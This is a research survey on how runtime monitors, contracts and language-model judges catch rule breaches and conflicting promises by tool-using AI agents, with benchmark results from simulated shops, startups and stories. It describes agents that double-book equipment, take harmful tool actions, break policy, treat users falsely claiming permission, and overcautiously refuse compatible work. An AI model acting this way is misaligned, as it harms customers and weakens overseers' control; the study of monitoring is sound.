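A monitor can apply a rule about consent only if the log shows who consented. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three existing collections of agent logs, using five general rules. Each rule requires approval before one kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, paying, sending information out, or changing a setting.

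At least one rule fired on 36 (29.3%) of 123 harmless runs that GPT-4o produced while doing office, travel and banking tasks. The rate was 11.1% for travel and 79.2% for banking, where legitimate tasks often involve payments.

Missing information in the logs caused most of these false alarms. None of the 6,899 GPT-4o runs in this collection, harmless or not, contained an approval, because the user gave the task in a single message and had no later turn in which to approve anything. A rule that requires approval before a payment therefore fired on every payment, and a list of forbidden words would have worked equally well. In the other two collections, explicit approvals appeared in 1.2% and 0.4% of the logs. None of the three collections recorded the time of each event or the state of the system before and after it. The researchers had to write their own logs to show that a monitor can accept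 a 12-hour-old consent and reject a 48-hour-old one.

In 52.5% of the 1,980 simulated customer-service runs in τ-bench, users explicitly gave permission before the agent changed anything. But they did so in ordinary sentences, and none of the 26 tools recorded an approval. A monitor for the cancellation rule would need a language model to turn "yes, go ahead" into a consent event for the right booking, which would introduce errors.

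More specific rules reduced the false alarms. When the payment rule fired only for payees who did not appear in earlier account records, the share of harmless banking runs with an alarm fell from 44% to 24%. That comparison covers only 25 runs. Across 700 harmless banking runs by various models, the narrower rule removed 75 alarms. A commitment monitor could similarly check whether the customer agreed to cancel this particular booking, instead of looking for any approval in the log.

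The results also depended on how the monitor sorted tools into types. It matched keywords in the tools' names, which gave the right type for 47 of 54 tools. In an early version, the keyword "ack", meant to catch acknowledgements, also matched the names of Slack tools. With other ways of sorting the tools, the monitor raised an alarm on 26.0% to 43.9% of harmless runs.

Kekatos and colleagues propose that agent software record twelve fields for each event, including the time, the object, the recipient, an approval number and the state before and after. The harness already has this information when it calls a tool, so recording it takes little extra work. A useful addition for tracking commitments would be the number of the ledger entry that the action fulfils, changes or ends.

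### Checking each action against a contract

A monitor that runs before each tool call can prevent a violation as well as report it. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents such a monitor, ContrAgent, which checks the agent's actions against contracts. Each contract pairs an assumption about the agent's environment with a guarantee about what the agent does if the assumption holds. In one example, the agent must get approval before any refund and may refund at most $42. If it tries to refund $50, the system blocks the call and returns a short explanation so the agent can try something else.

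The main test used customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and hotels. Company procedures permitted some tasks and forbade others. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google has since replaced.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedures given | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedures in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
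| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The prompt and the second model prevented most violations, but they also stopped a lot of legitimate work. With a weaker model as the agent, procedures in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

These figures depend on how well the contracts cover the procedures. In a separate replay of 5,435 recorded runs that had broken a procedure, the contracts detected 75.1%. Most of the rest broke requirements that no contract covered. A rule can also be correct but so unimportant that few shop owners would want an alarm each time it is broken. In another customer-service test, 97–99% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's successful runs broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn.

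Before the agent starts, ContrAgent tests whether some run could satisfy all the contracts, and it lists the minimal conflict sets if none could. During the run it checks each contract separately, so it can miss conflicts that arise along the way. Suppose one contract requires the agent to correct every invoice that a customer disputes, and another forbids changes to an invoice once the auditor has frozen it. The advance check passes because a run with no disputes satisfies both. If a customer disputes an invoice and the auditor then freezes it, the system would block the correction and, at the end of the session, remind the agent that it is due. Repeating the conflict check whenever an event creates a new obligation would catch such conflicts.

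A live monitor can look up missing information about the system's state, which is harder to do when checking an old log. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that query company records, for instance to check that a refund goes to the card that paid for the order. With these checks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 77.4% to 100% compliance with the rules on tool use and completed slightly more tasks. A commitment monitor could use the same kind of query to find out how many tents the shop has today.

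### How language models read long logs

Formal rules can check only what someone has encoded as events. A language-model judge can read a promise in its original wording and may notice a problem that nobody wrote a rule for, but its main difficulty is handling long trajectories.

The simplest approach is to give the judge the full text. This avoids losing information before the judge reads it, but a log of several weeks may not fit in the model's context window, and the model can overlook details even when it does. Wang and colleagues used language models to annotate full logs, but excluded seven logs of more than 200,000 characters because no person or model could read them in one pass.

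Another approach is to compress the log, keeping recent steps in detail and summarizing older ones. This lets the whole run fit, but a summary may drop the condition or date that a conflict depends on.

The judge can also search the log and read only the relevant steps. Before the agent confirms a tent for Ben for 16 to 18 October, the harness could fetch every earlier step about tents on those dates. This is quick enough to do before each new promise. But a search for "16 October" would miss an earlier promise worded as "Friday is fine. I'll keep a tent for you until Sunday." The search is more reliable if a ledger stores the calendar dates each promise covers.

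### Tracing a failure back to one step

Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, combine compression with selective reading. Given a failed run, their system TrajDebug looks for the critical error, which is the earliest step that would have turned the failure into a success if the agent had got it right. It works as follows:

1. A language model prepares three versions of each step, of up to 3,000, 1,200 and 600 characters. The shortest keeps general progress, important names and open commitments.
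2. The judge goes through the run step by step, reading nearby steps in detail and distant ones in brief. For each mistake it must quote both the wrong statement and the instruction, earlier result or other statement that this contradicts. It discards any mistake without both quotations.
3. The system groups mistakes that contradict the same thing. It then checks whether the agent corrected them and whether they had lasting effects, such as an order that the agent can't undo.
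4. From the groups with lasting effects, a language model picks the one that best explains the failure.

In one 49-step run, a customer with a $200 budget asked an airline's agent for changes to a reservation, including an upgrade to business class. Upgrading both flights cost too much, so at step 25 the agent offered to upgrade only the outbound flight, although airline policy required the same class for every flight in a reservation. The agent then spent about twenty steps on failed payments before transferring the customer to a person. TrajDebug found 15 mistakes, sorted them into nine groups, kept four as candidates, and correctly picked the one at step 25. The offer conflicted with a standing rule, and the judge could have detected the conflict at that step, before the payments failed.

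Across seven test sets with 869 failed runs, TrajDebug identified exactly the right step 34.11% of the time, averaged over the sets. The same model scored 25.69% when it simply read the log, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the other models prompted this way, scored 31.29%. On coding runs, which averaged about 120 steps, TrajDebug scored 24.41%. TrajDebug relied on compressing long text. When the researchers cut the text off instead, average accuracy on two of the sets fell from 38.58% to 17.56%, below the 30.10% from simply reading the log.

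The requirement for two quotations would suit a conflict detector, because a person needs only seconds to check a report that quotes the promises to Dana and the auditor. For the two tents and three customers, the report would need to quote each booking and give the number of tents in stock.

TrajDebug works only on runs already known to have failed, so it can't give warnings during a run. A live version would also have to ignore many errors that don't matter. In 50 failed runs, annotators found 381 errors, of which 50 were critical. The agents later repaired 61.9% of the others. Even the annotators agreed only moderately about what counted as an error (kappa 0.538).

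Qi and colleagues also gave the diagnoses to an agent that then repeated the failed tasks. Its average success rate rose from 78.07% to 88.87%, but a simple prompt to find and explain the critical error raised it to about 87.3%. An agent that has promised one tent to two real customers can't start the task over, so for commitments an early warning is more useful than a good diagnosis afterwards.

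### Longer logs and lenient judges

In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested judges on both successful and failed runs. People labelled each of 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs as helpful, neutral or wrong. Step accuracy is the share of steps that the judge labels as people did. First-error accuracy is the share of runs in which the judge and the people agree on the first wrong step, or agree that there is none.

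The best of 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning on, had a step accuracy of 81.6% and a first-error accuracy of 65.8%. On the longest quarter of the runs in each source dataset, the models' first-error accuracy fell by 10.79 to 21.67 percentage points and their step accuracy by 3.8 to 13.49 points. Even the group with the longest runs, failed customer-service tasks, averaged only about 16 agent steps, which is short for a long-horizon agent. A log covering months of work would probably be much harder to judge.

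The models also tended to label steps as helpful when they were not. This leniency matters for detecting conflicting commitments, because the step that creates a conflict often looks like good service. When an agent accepts Ben's booking, it answers politely, calls the right tool and receives a confirmation. The step is wrong only because of two earlier bookings, which the judge has to take into account.

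### Noticing a conflict and mentioning it

A model may be able to recognize a conflict and still not bring it up. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConInstruct*, wrote 100 detailed writing requests and added contradictory requirements, such as "exactly five sentences" and "at least 10 sentences". They first asked models directly whether each request contained a conflict. They scored the answers by F1, which combines precision P (the share of reported conflicts that are real) and recall R (the share of real conflicts that the model reports):

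F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

When asked about conflicts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3% on requests with at most one. When it was given requests with one or two conflicts and not asked about them, it mentioned the conflict in only 45% of its replies, asking the user what to do in 36% and resolving the conflict itself in 9%. GPT-4o scored 84.9% when asked, but when not asked, it answered without mentioning the conflict 97.5% of the time.

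Telling the models to look for conflicts and ask about them helped, but it also led to unnecessary questions. GPT-4o then asked for clarification on 96% of requests with one conflict, up from 1%, but also on 40% of requests with no conflict. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked on 82% and 28%, respectively. An agent that queried four in ten ordinary bookings would annoy its customers, so a separate check that interrupts only when it finds a conflict seems better than a standing instruction to ask.

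The newest model in the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and current models may flag conflicts more often. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), a study of agents that receive conflicting instructions, also examines how often replies flag the conflict. Both works concern instructions to the model. An agent's own promises may be harder to compare because they may be weeks apart in the log, whereas ConInstruct puts both requirements in one message.

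### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | What it tends to miss | When it can warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor for each rule separately | Formal rules and a log of events | Promises that are unbroken but incompatible | When the agent breaks a rule, or just before |
| Monitor for all rules together | The same, plus facts such as stock levels | Promises and facts that nobody has encoded | As soon as the agent can't keep every promise |
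| Judge that reads the full log | A log that the model can read in one pass | Details in long logs | At intervals or after the run |
| Judge that reads compressed views | Accurate summaries | Conditions and dates missing from the summaries | At intervals or after the run |
| Judge that searches for relevant steps | Consistent names and dates | Promises in unexpected wording | Before each new promise |

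The methods fail on different cases, so combining them makes sense. A language model can extract promises and quote their wording, and a program can then test whether they can all be kept. The single-turn checker for empty commitments already divides the work this way. A language-model judge can read the rest of the log for problems the program has no rule for, and a person can review the judge's findings.

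A warning also has to change what the agent does. In 31% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent or tool detected a problem, but no response removed the error. ContrAgent's contracts were effective partly because the harness blocked the call regardless of how the agent interpreted the explanation.

### Precision, recall and warning time

To measure a conflict detector, we need to decide what counts as one conflict. The minimal conflict set is a natural unit, because it contains exactly the promises that clash. Let T be the minimal conflict sets that really occur in a trajectory and D the sets that the detector reports. Then

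precision = |D ∩ T| / |D| and recall = |D ∩ T| / |T|.

A detector that reports the same conflict every morning should get credit for it once. Partly correct reports need a separate score. Suppose two tents are promised to Ana, Ben and Cleo, and the detector names only Ana and Ben. The shortage is real, but someone reading the report may wrongly conclude that two tents are too few for two customers. Warnings about possible conflicts, such as two open offers of one car, also need their own score, because many of these conflicts will resolve without anyone acting.

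Precision depends heavily on how common conflicts are. Suppose an agent makes 2,000 bookings, 20 of which create a conflict. A detector that catches 90% of the conflicts and wrongly flags 5% of the other bookings raises 18 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so its precision is about 15%. On a test set in which half the bookings create conflicts, the same detector would have a precision of about 95%. ConInstruct's F1 scores come from test sets that are about half conflicts, so they are a poor guide to how many false alarms a working shop would get.

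Warning time is the time from the first correct alarm to the moment the agent breaks a promise. Suppose Ben's booking on 7 October creates a conflict over tents for 16 October, and the shop can't get another tent. If the detector raises an alarm on 9 October, the warning time is seven days. But if Ben can change his travel plans only until 11 October, the shop has two days to ask him. Two other intervals are therefore worth measuring: the time from the start of the conflict to the alarm, and the time from the alarm to the last chance for a good remedy.

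In the study by Kekatos and colleagues, 1,931 GPT-4o runs ended in a harmful action. A rule fired before the harmful call in 52.4% of these runs, only at that call in 17.7%, and never in 29.9%. When a rule fired early, the median lead was one tool call, which is enough to stop a deletion but not to renegotiate a booking.

An average warning time can mislead because it leaves out conflicts the detector missed. A detector that catches one easy conflict a month ahead would look better than one that catches twenty a week ahead. A fairer measure is the share of all conflicts that the detector catches at least a set time, such as three days, before the breach.

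### The missing test set

To calculate recall, researchers need trajectories in which someone has identified every conflict. A search of papers from 2026 found no test set that labels incompatible commitments across agent trajectories.

The nearest equivalent to the test a commitment monitor needs comes from storytelling. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) presents 100 story outlines based on film synopses, each with events that the story must include. After each turn, a program checks whether the story is still consistent and the required events are still possible. When users tried to derail the story, GPT-5.2, the best model tested, passed this check for 20 turns in 42% of runs. The most common failure was contradicting an established fact.

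*NeuroState-Bench* (2026) tests whether the commitments an agent states when questioned match those its task defines. Agents that did well on the tasks did not always do well on this measure. The benchmark does not compare an agent's commitments with each other. The benchmark by Tang and colleagues has labelled promises, but it uses simulated tools and each test lasts one turn, so there is no earlier promise to compare with a new one.

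People would find it hard to label conflicts in long logs, given how often they disagree about simpler errors. It may be easier to generate the labels in a simulated business, where a program records every booking and each day's stock and can calculate any shortfalls. The test set should include cases that only look like conflicts, such as a fourth booking at a shop with two tents after two earlier customers have cancelled. Otherwise a detector could score well by flagging a conflict whenever the shop has many bookings.

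## Conflicts measured in long-running simulations

A simulated business has a complete record of its bookings and stock, so a program can calculate on any day whether the business will be able to keep all its promises to customers. Huang and colleagues did this for OutfitterBench, their simulated equipment-rental shop. Their figures are probably the most direct measurements available of how often language-model agents take on conflicting commitments.

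### How the rental shop works

The agent manages a shop in Beijing for 200 days. It starts with 3,000 Chinese yuan (CNY) in cash and 27 items of equipment, and it can buy more from a catalogue of 46 products. Some customers book up to two weeks ahead and others walk in. The agent decides which bookings to accept, but the program automatically serves walk-in customers at closing time with whatever equipment is ready. To keep a tent for a later booking, the agent has to limit how many tents walk-in customers can take on earlier dates.

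Many bookings need several kinds of equipment together, such as a table, chairs and cookware, so a single missing item can make one fail. Confirming a booking fixes the products, quantities, dates and price. The agent can still cancel before pickup, but the shop then owes the customer compensation. With N days' notice, it pays the share

α(N) = 1 − 0.75 × min(N/7, 1)

of the first day's rent. That is 25% with a week's notice or more, and 100% on the day of pickup.

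Each day begins with a fresh session, but the agent can use its 43 tools to look up every booking, the state of every item and its own notes. It also receives the same instructions every morning, including two facts relevant to the mistakes described below: returned equipment needs cleaning and can't go out again the same day, and a confirmed booking doesn't guarantee that the shop will have the stock.

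### Measuring projected gaps

Huang and colleagues use two measures of conflict, and ordinary code computes both from the shop's records, without a language-model judge. One is the rate of projected gaps, which are forecast shortages of equipment that accepted bookings need. At the end of each day, the program forecasts how many units of each product will be ready on each future date. It counts the units in the shop and adds those in the cleaning queue, on hire or on order from the dates it expects them to be ready, allowing one day for cleaning after each return. Let S(k, d) be the forecast supply of product k on date d, and D(k, d) the number of units that pending bookings need. A booking has a projected gap if

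D(k, d) > S(k, d)

for at least one product and date that it uses. The rate is the number of booking-days with a gap divided by all pending booking-days, so a booking that stays open for ten days counts ten times.

The program marks every booking that uses the scarce item, without deciding which customer comes first. If a shop has two tents and three bookings for the same weekend, all three have a gap. One mistake can affect several bookings for many days, so the rate is not a count of conflicts.

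A projected gap also doesn't prove that the bookings are incompatible. The agent may still be able to buy another tent or agree on new dates with a customer. Some gaps aren't caused by a second commitment, for instance when a tent comes back damaged.

The other measure isolates the gaps that the agent's own actions cause. The program runs the forecast immediately before and after an action, and counts the action if an earlier booking has enough equipment in the first forecast but not in the second. The rate is the number of counted actions divided by the number of actions that affect a product an existing booking needs.

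These forecasts use only records that the agent could look up, so a shop could run the same calculation live as a capacity check before accepting each booking. The check's accuracy as a detector is uncertain because Huang and colleagues do not report what share of projected gaps ended in a failed booking.

### How often the agents overcommitted the shop

Seven models each ran the shop once in each of two simulated worlds with different random customers and events. The table shows the average of each model's two runs. A confirmation is a call in which the agent accepts a plan and date that the customer has approved. Calendar is a fixed set of rules that Huang and colleagues wrote for comparison. They did not compute its gaps.

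| Manager | Pending booking-days with a gap | Confirmations that left an earlier booking short | Bookings fulfilled | Compensation paid (CNY) | Value created (CNY) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 6% | 2% | 96% | 241 | 2,557 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7% | 2% | 91% | 473 | 636 |
| GPT 6 Luna | 9% | 5% | 94% | 229 | 947 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 21% | 14% | 85% | 803 | 736 |
| Kimi K3 | 22% | 20% | 81% | 987 | 155 |
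| GLM 5.2 | 31% | 17% | 73% | 1,578 | −231 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34% | 20% | 79% | 1,324 | −573 |
| Calendar | – | – | 92% | 263 | 1,120 |

GPT 6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT 6 Luna had fewer gaps than the other four models in both worlds. In one world, the highest rate among these three was 9% and the lowest among the other four was 23%. In the other, the figures were 9% and 16%.

With only two runs per model, the order within each group means little. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, had gaps on 41% of booking-days in one world and 27% in the other. Some of the rates for confirmations come from very few cases, such as three of 40 and one of 53 for GPT 6 Luna.

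In 12 of the 14 runs, the rate of gaps was higher one or two days before pickup than overall, averaging 43% for GLM 5.2. If most gaps were harmless, for example because a delivery was on its way, we would expect the rate to fall as pickup approached. Short-notice bookings may explain part of the difference, since they make up more of the late observations.

Excluding bookings that customers cancelled for their own reasons, the three models with few gaps fulfilled 91–96% of bookings, while the others fulfilled 73–85%. Compensation was a serious cost for the worst performers, and GLM 5.2 paid out nearly half of the shop's starting value.

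Calendar stocks twelve products at fixed prices. It accepts a booking only if the rent exceeds the cleaning cost and its forecast shows no conflict with existing bookings. It created more value than four of the seven models in both worlds, and only GPT 6.1 Sol beat it in both. It still failed to fulfil 8% of its bookings. A check at acceptance cannot prevent shortages that arise later from late returns or repairs, and Calendar never asks customers in advance to change their plans. It also had fewer opportunities for conflict, because it served about 157 bookings per run while the models served 207 to 297.

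Profit is a poor guide to how well an agent avoids conflicts. MiMo V2.6 Flash had gaps about three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5 and still made slightly more money. Opus lost income by charging too little. It charged less than GPT 6.1 Sol in 75 of the 77 pairs of matching bookings that both fulfilled.

### The double-booked lantern

GPT 6.1 Sol had the best record, yet it booked its only long-runtime lantern twice.

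| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 78 | The agent accepts a booking that needs the lantern on days 90 to 92 |
| 82 | It looks up that booking, then accepts another that needs the lantern on days 89 to 92 |
| 88 | It notices the double booking |
| 89 | The customer who booked on day 82 collects the lantern |
| 90 | The agent cancels the booking from day 78, and the shop pays 40.50 CNY |

Huang and colleagues replayed the decision on day 82. Accepting the new booking meant that neither customer's order could be filled completely, while declining it kept a lantern available for the earlier customer.

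The agent took six days to notice the conflict, which made cancelling more expensive. The shop cancelled on the day of pickup, so it owed the full first day's rent. Cancelling the same booking with a week's notice would have cost about 10 CNY, and cancelling on day 88 about 32 CNY. By day 88 it was also too late to propose a change of plan to the customer due on day 89, because the shop can do so only until two days before pickup. The agent tried to renegotiate with the other customer but failed.

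This one mistake also added to the rate of projected gaps more than once. Two bookings were short on each of the seven days from day 82 to day 88, which makes 14 of the run's 198 booking-days.

In the same run, the agent promised a tent for days 83 to 86 but left in place a rule that let the program rent it to walk-in customers. On day 81 the program, rather than the agent, made the conflicting commitment by renting the tent to a walk-in customer. The customer returned it on day 84, so the shop had to cancel the booking.

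At other times the same model planned well. In the other world, it counted six chairs ready and four more that would be clean before the next morning, when bookings would need seven. It limited walk-in customers to two chairs for one day and none the day after, and the shop fulfilled all five of the next day's bookings.

Claude Opus 5.5 made a mistake like the one with the lantern. On day 129, while preparing for a shortage of chairs four days later, it checked the cleaning queue. The queue also showed that the sleeping bags and pads for the next morning's booking would not be ready in time. The agent kept working on the chairs, and that booking failed.

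DeepSeek's mistakes often had a different cause. By day 39 of one run, it had written down the cleaning rule and used it correctly. On day 178, it had one chair ready for a booking that needed three, and other chairs were due back on the day of pickup. The agent concluded that the shop must allow equipment to go out again on the day it comes back, because the booking was already confirmed for that day. It saved this in its notes and relied on it the next day. The chairs came back on time on day 180 but were still in cleaning when the customer arrived. A commitment ledger would not have prevented this failure, because the agent knew about the booking but was wrong about the rule.

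### Giving up one booking to keep another

Some cancellations were sensible. On day 184, DeepSeek had two bookings due the next morning and was one sleeping bag and one pad short. Cancelling either booking would have resolved the conflict. One was worth 73.50 CNY in rent and the other 13.20 CNY. The agent compared the rents, the compensation and the risk of waiting, then cancelled the cheaper booking at a cost of 7.86 CNY and fulfilled the other. Similarly, Claude Opus 5.5 cancelled a booking worth 29 CNY, at a cost of 5.18 CNY, instead of buying a second tent for 89.61 CNY.

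The share of bookings fulfilled counts these choices as failures, just like the lantern, so a low figure may reflect some good decisions as well as mistakes.

The simulation also makes cancelling more attractive than it would be for most real shops. Its customers follow fixed rules and random draws, so a cancellation costs the shop compensation but doesn't harm its reputation. A real customer who loses a camping trip the night before might leave a bad review or never come back, even after receiving 7.86 CNY.

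An agent can also be too cautious and refuse work that is compatible with its commitments. GPT 6 Luna withheld a sleeping pad from walk-in customers for twelve days before a booking needed it, although a customer could have rented the pad and returned it a week before the pickup. Huang and colleagues measured how common this was by taking 40 days from each run and testing whether the shop could have made one more unit of some product available to walk-in customers. On 31% of those days for GPT 6 Luna and 12.5% for GPT 6.1 Sol, this would have earned more without leaving a booking short. An evaluation that counted only conflicts would reward an agent for refusing compatible work.

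### Accepting more tasks than the staff can finish

Working hours can run out in the same way as tents. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain et al., 2026) had twelve models run a startup for a simulated year, three times each. The company has eight employees it can't replace, and it earns money by accepting tasks, each with a deadline and a stated amount of work. If it misses a deadline, it loses 35% of the advertised reward. Employees who work on several tasks at once split their output among them. The model sees only its last 20 turns and a scratchpad of its own notes, which appears in its instructions on every turn.

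In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a sound rule on its scratchpad at turn 7. It would accept a task only if

required work ÷ total staff output per hour < hours until the deadline.

It also wrote that it would do one task at a time, but at turn 8 it accepted four tasks without inspecting any of them. Over its three runs it averaged 7.2 active tasks at once, while no other model averaged more than 2.5.

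The formula is correct only in combination with the rule about doing one task at a time, because it tests each task as if the company had no other work. Suppose the staff complete 20 units of work an hour, and two tasks each need 800 units within 60 working hours. Each takes 40 hours, so each passes the test. Together they take 80 hours, and the company can finish only one on time. If it divides the staff equally, both tasks finish after 80 hours and both are late. For tasks that start now and share the same staff, a correct test has to hold at every deadline d:

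total work due by d ÷ staff output per hour ≤ d.

In the run with the scratchpad rule, 17 tasks failed. About 41% of them would have succeeded if all eight employees had worked on them. Another 18% failed because the agent chose employees poorly suited to the work.

A further 12% came from deceptive clients whose tasks the agent accepted again without noting that these tasks kept failing. About a third of the clients in the simulation are deceptive, and once the agent accepts one of their tasks, the work grows to at least three times what the client stated. Even a company with nothing else to do would find it nearly impossible to finish such a task on time, so its failure isn't a conflict between commitments. He and colleagues attribute 47% of bankruptcies to the failure to recognize these clients, so the bankruptcy figures are a poor measure of overcommitment.

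Each task in the 41% was possible with the whole staff working on it, but a better division of staff might have met every deadline, so even this figure doesn't measure incompatible commitments. To determine whether the commitments were incompatible, a program would have to search for a schedule that fits all the tasks open at the time.

The instructions may have contributed to the problem, because they tell the model to run several tasks at once when possible, though they also say that employees then divide their output. But all twelve models received the same instructions, and most took on far fewer tasks than Sonnet. Claude Opus 4.6, which earned the most, also wrote down a rule of one task at a time and averaged two active tasks. Developers have since replaced many of these models, so the rates may no longer apply, but the later models in the rental shop still made the same kind of mistake.

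### What the 42% in the storytelling test counts

The 42% figure for GPT-5.2 in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* is easy to misread as the share of commitments that the model kept. It is the share of stories that lasted 20 turns without a conflict of any kind, and the checker looks for three kinds:

| Kind of conflict | Example | Runs with this conflict, GPT-5.2 | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|---|
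| With an established fact | A character on the ship's bridge is suddenly standing in a doorway elsewhere | 40% | 40–68% |
| With a commitment about the plot | A character names the villain before the story has given any way to know | 24% | 24–54% |
| With the player's action | The player sends a message and the narrator describes deleting it | 31% | 11–31% |

The figures in the table cover whole runs of up to 100 turns, and one response can contain more than one kind of conflict.

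Each story has about twelve commitments on average. They are probably compatible, because the researchers drew them from the plots of finished films, and each film's own story should satisfy them all. A conflict usually means that the narrator broke a commitment, for instance by telling events in the wrong order. The checker also reports a conflict if a required event has become impossible, which is closer to what a conflict detector has to find. The published rates combine both kinds of conflict.

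The narrator receives the full list of commitments and current facts on every turn, and the models still broke commitments on that list. This makes the test useful evidence about the role of forgetting. Pressure from the player seems to matter more than forgetting. GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, broke plot commitments in 26% of runs in the standard test, where the player tries to disrupt the story, and in 9% of runs with a cooperative player.

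Adding a memory system called HiAgent to GPT-4o-mini lowered the rate from 26% to 4%, but the share of runs in which the narrator ignored the player's action rose from 13% to 38%. Each run ends at its first confirmed conflict, so when more runs end with one kind of conflict, there are fewer chances to observe other kinds. The improvement is probably partly real, because the average run also lengthened from 22 turns to 30.

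All these rates depend on which language model does the checking. With three different checkers, the rate of commitment conflicts for GPT-4o-mini was 26%, 32% and 41%.

### Simulations that score only money

Two other business simulations do not measure conflicting commitments. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had models run a software company for 500 simulated days and scored them on the cash left at the end. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulated vending-machine business scored on its bank balance after a year. As the rental shop shows, an agent with many conflicts can earn more than one with few, so these scores can't replace a count of conflicts.

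According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces in a related test. This doesn't show that its commitments were incompatible, because it may have been able to keep the truces.

### Forgetting, poor forecasts or incomplete checks

Forgetting doesn't explain the best-documented cases of conflicting commitments. GPT 6.1 Sol looked up the lantern booking before it accepted a conflicting one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written its rule one turn earlier, and the scratchpad was still in its instructions. DeepSeek's instructions included the cleaning rule on the day the model concluded the opposite.

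He and colleagues also tested whether a longer memory helps by giving four models their last 20, 30, 40 or 50 turns. Three models earned the most with 30 turns and one with 20, and all four earned less when given more turns than that. The experiment measured earnings, not conflicts, but it gives no reason to expect that more remembered text would solve the problem. Forgetting may still explain some failures. For example, Grok 4.20 accepted a task in March and neither finished nor cancelled it in the 81 days before the company went bankrupt.

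Poor forecasting also explains some failures, since nobody can know exactly when a customer will return a tent. But many of the conflicts in the rental shop could be spotted without a forecast. Huang and colleagues compared new bookings with a simple calendar in which every customer returns equipment on time, nothing breaks and the cleaning queue is never full. They made the comparison twice, first letting equipment go out again on the day it came back, then allowing a day for cleaning. The table gives the share of new bookings that didn't fit the calendar, with the lowest and highest figures from each group's runs.

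| Models | Reuse on the day of return | One day for cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.1 Sol, GPT 6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 | 1–4% | 1–7% |
| MiMo, Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek | 5–10% | 10–32% |

Even on this ideal calendar, the four weaker models accepted many bookings they had no equipment for. Between half and about 70% of those bookings would have fitted if the shop had not needed a day for cleaning, so these models' largest problem seems to have been that they knew the cleaning rule but applied it only some of the time. A few of the bookings may have been reasonable, because the agent could have planned to buy equipment later.

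In CEO-Bench, models had to predict their cash four weeks ahead. In the opening weeks, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than three models that went bankrupt in every run. This is at most suggestive evidence that better forecasts kept the two Claude models in business, because stronger models are likely to be better at most things.

The most convincing explanation for the stronger models' gaps in the rental shop is that they checked the booking or shortage they were working on but not another commitment in the same records. The lantern and sleeping bag cases both fit this explanation. It is unknown how many of the other gaps do, because Huang and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their findings and did not sort every gap by cause.

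An experiment could settle much of this by giving the same models a tool that compares each proposed booking with all pending ones, then counting the gaps that remain. Huang and colleagues recommend testing this kind of support. Calendar has such a check built in, but it is only partial evidence that the tool would help, because Calendar also differs from the models in its prices, stock and the number of bookings it takes.

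The results may also overstate the problem for agents that can write programs. The models in the rental shop had only the shop's own tools and could not run code. Chen and colleagues found that in CEO-Bench, where agents can run code, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to track when payments would arrive and how many customers would leave. A program to count the lanterns promised for each day would be much shorter, but the agent would still have to think of running it before accepting the next booking.

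## Commitments to several users or partner agents

Unlike the agents in the rental shop, many agents can't look up every promise that has been made, because they work with other agents that keep their own logs. Conflicting promises may be spread across several of those logs. An agent that serves several people may see all the promises but be unable to discuss them, because those people keep things from each other. The people may also differ in authority, but seniority alone doesn't let someone release the agent from a promise to somebody else.

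### Explaining a conflict without revealing a secret

Suppose an agent manages the calendar of Maya, a department head. On Monday it promises Ben an hour with her at 3 p.m. on Thursday. On Tuesday Ana, from human resources, asks for the same hour to discuss closing Ben's team, and the agent agrees without checking. Maya can't attend both meetings, so the commitments are incompatible. When the agent notices on Wednesday, it can't tell Ben why Maya is busy.

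A conflict report that quotes both promises should go only to people entitled to read both. Anyone else needs a version limited to the promise made to them and what they can do about it.

| Recipient | What the agent can say |
|---|---|
| Maya | Ben and Ana both have 3 p.m. on Thursday. Which meeting should move? |
| Ana | Maya has another commitment at that hour. Would Friday work? |
| Ben | I can no longer guarantee 3 p.m. on Thursday. Would Friday work? |

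Even the short version lets Ben guess that human resources displaced the staff meeting, if he knows that no one else can. Someone who asks about every hour in turn can work out when Maya is busy, so offering two or three alternative times is safer than answering each question. Inventing an excuse would be worse than giving the short version, because Ben might act on it.

Secrecy also makes it harder to ask Ben for a release. He might give up the hour for an emergency but not for a routine meeting, and the agent can't tell him which it is. Maya knows about both meetings, so she should choose which one moves.

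### Three tests with several users

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models on Muses-Bench, a benchmark for agents that serve several people. It has three scenarios:

- **Conflicting instructions.** Two to ten users with different levels of authority make requests, and the agent has to decide which to follow. One score is the F1 between the requests it accepts and those it should accept. Another is the share of checkable requirements that its answer meets, such as a word limit.
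- **Access control.** The agent guards something confidential, such as a salary database, and has a list of who may see it. Other users try to get it, in some versions by pressing the agent or falsely claiming permission. The privacy score is the share of unauthorized users who get nothing, and the utility score is the share of authorized users who get what they asked for.
- **Meetings.** The agent has to find a time that suits every required participant.

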